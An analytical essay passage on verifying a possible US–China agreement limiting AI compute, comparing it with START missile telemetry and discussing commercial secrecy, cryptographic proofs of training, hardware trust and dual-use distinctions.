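Governments ran the missile tests and could decide what to reveal, but companies own many of the largest data centres, and those companies have customers, investors and competitors. A government that signed an AI agreement would be promising to reveal secrets that belong to these companies and their customers. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) describe the leading AI laboratories as powerful actors that can change global security faster than governments can design rules.

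Private ownership of data centres is less of an obstacle to verification than it may seem. Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah owned by the Hercules company, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the ban on chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues also cite domestic inspections, such as those by the two resident inspectors that the American nuclear regulator places at every commercial nuclear power plant. Their draft agreement would leave data centres in private hands.

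Commercial secrecy can still defeat a verification proposal. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons over concerns about proprietary information. The missile plant in Utah had one main customer, the American government, whereas a large data centre may hold the private data of millions of people, many of them in countries that have not signed the agreement. START's promise to keep the tapes confidential protected two governments from publicity, but it would not satisfy a company that feared its methods would reach a competitor in the monitoring state.

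### Proving a fact without handing over the tape

The best answer to these worries is that AI monitors might not need anything like START's telemetry tapes. Under START, the only practical way to show that a missile complied was to hand over recordings that contained much more information than the treaty required. Cryptography may make it possible to prove a single fact and keep the rest secret.

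Suppose that after a missile test, the Soviet Union could have given the Americans a fingerprint of the recording, then a mathematical proof that the readings behind the fingerprint implied a throw-weight below 4,000 kilograms. The Americans would have learned that one fact without seeing the engine data. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring side could have detected more cheating without learning more that it could exploit. Some researchers want to use such tools for nuclear weapons, as in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

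For missiles, the proof would have shown that the calculation followed from the sensor readings, but not that the readings were a true record of the flight. A proof suits AI better because the activity that the agreement limits is itself a calculation, so the proof can cover the steps of training directly, without relying on sensors.

The proofs are slow to generate for now. With the proof system that Cankaya cites, 10,000 A100 chips would need about 12 years to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 10 trillion tokens, and that excludes the additional work of training. Proving a random one percent would take the same chips about six weeks. That would be expensive, though perhaps not absurd for an agreement between great powers, and the methods are likely to improve. Until then, the sealed room in Cankaya's design could serve a similar purpose.

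A proof also covers only the work the owner submits. It can't show that the same chips did no other work during the same period, so the monitoring side would still need meters, taps and inspectors.

### What both sides would still have to trust

If a chip reports on its own work, the monitoring side must trust that the chip matches its published design and contains no hidden way to falsify those reports. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Engineers would need to scan a finished chip and compare the result with the design files, and find ways to check large numbers of chips for such flaws. According to Scher and colleagues, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. China would therefore rely on an American design for much of its evidence about American behaviour. The United States would have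 the same worry about data centres filled with Chinese chips.

Separate devices avoid some of this, because both sides could inspect a simple tap more thoroughly than a modern AI chip. They would also need tamper-proof enclosures and, for the analysis, small groups of computers that both accepted. Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to deal with every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until those methods improve substantially.

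It is unclear how long it would take to develop chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state with much to lose if caught. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years, and knew of no significant progress in the year or more since.

Monitoring telemetry required the Americans to trust much less than cryptographic verification of AI compute would, since they built their own receivers and used Russian machines only to process the tapes. Cryptography would greatly reduce what each side had to reveal, but each side would depend on equipment that the other had designed or installed, or could physically access. Because a state cannot take back a secret it has revealed, it may be better to rely on equipment that engineers can test before the agreement begins.

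### Can anyone tell civilian computing from military?

Even perfect monitoring of chips may not tell a defence ministry whether a rival is using AI to gain a military advantage. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine how civilian uses affect the control of 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitors need to inspect more closely when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, closer inspection exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

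| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Agreements are easiest here. | Warships and aircraft. States limit inspections or rely on their own intelligence. |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Nuclear material. States accept intrusive inspections. | Cyber weapons, and satellites since about 1970. Agreements usually fail. |

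Missiles were once hard to separate from civilian rockets. When the superpowers discussed a freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos, and the space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known sites. SALT's negotiators therefore no longer had to worry about civilian rockets, and all the telemetry agreements came after this problem had largely gone away.

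Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the hardest group, which they call the "dead zone". They argue that signs of military use would probably be hidden in a system's code, and that states would refuse to show the code because it might reveal too much about their other weapons and products. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, using the telemetry precedent for AI would mean applying a lesson from the most favourable case to the least favourable.

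A limit on computing partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the user's purpose. A cap of 10²⁴ operations would apply equally to a hospital, a search company and an army. Monitors would have to distinguish large training runs from other work, which is easier than distinguishing military code from civilian code. But both countries would give up civilian benefits as well as military ones, and Vaynman and Volpe start from the observation that states do not want to do this.

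Their data also don't test such a limit directly. They left out components such as microprocessors because these are not weapons by themselves. They say most of the excluded technologies are hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreements limit them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting these technologies, so the lack of agreements is weak evidence of what states would do if they came to fear large training runs.

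Even if monitors never ask about military use, inspecting a data centre could still expose any military plans and commercial secrets it may hold. Cryptographic methods are meant to reduce this risk. Whether AI computing stays in the dead zone may therefore depend on how well those methods work, a question Vaynman and Volpe did not consider. States could also make the technology easier to distinguish, as they did unintentionally when they put missiles in silos. The draft agreement moves in this direction by asking states to keep AI chips in declared buildings, apart from other computers where possible.

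Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states should instead make rules about behaviour, whose effects others can see. Two governments might agree, for example, not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Neither would have to open its data centres to inspectors, but each could respond only after the damage was done. Such rules might be acceptable for many military uses, but they would not help with the danger Scher and colleagues have in mind, an AI system that could destroy humanity, because there might be nobody left to respond.
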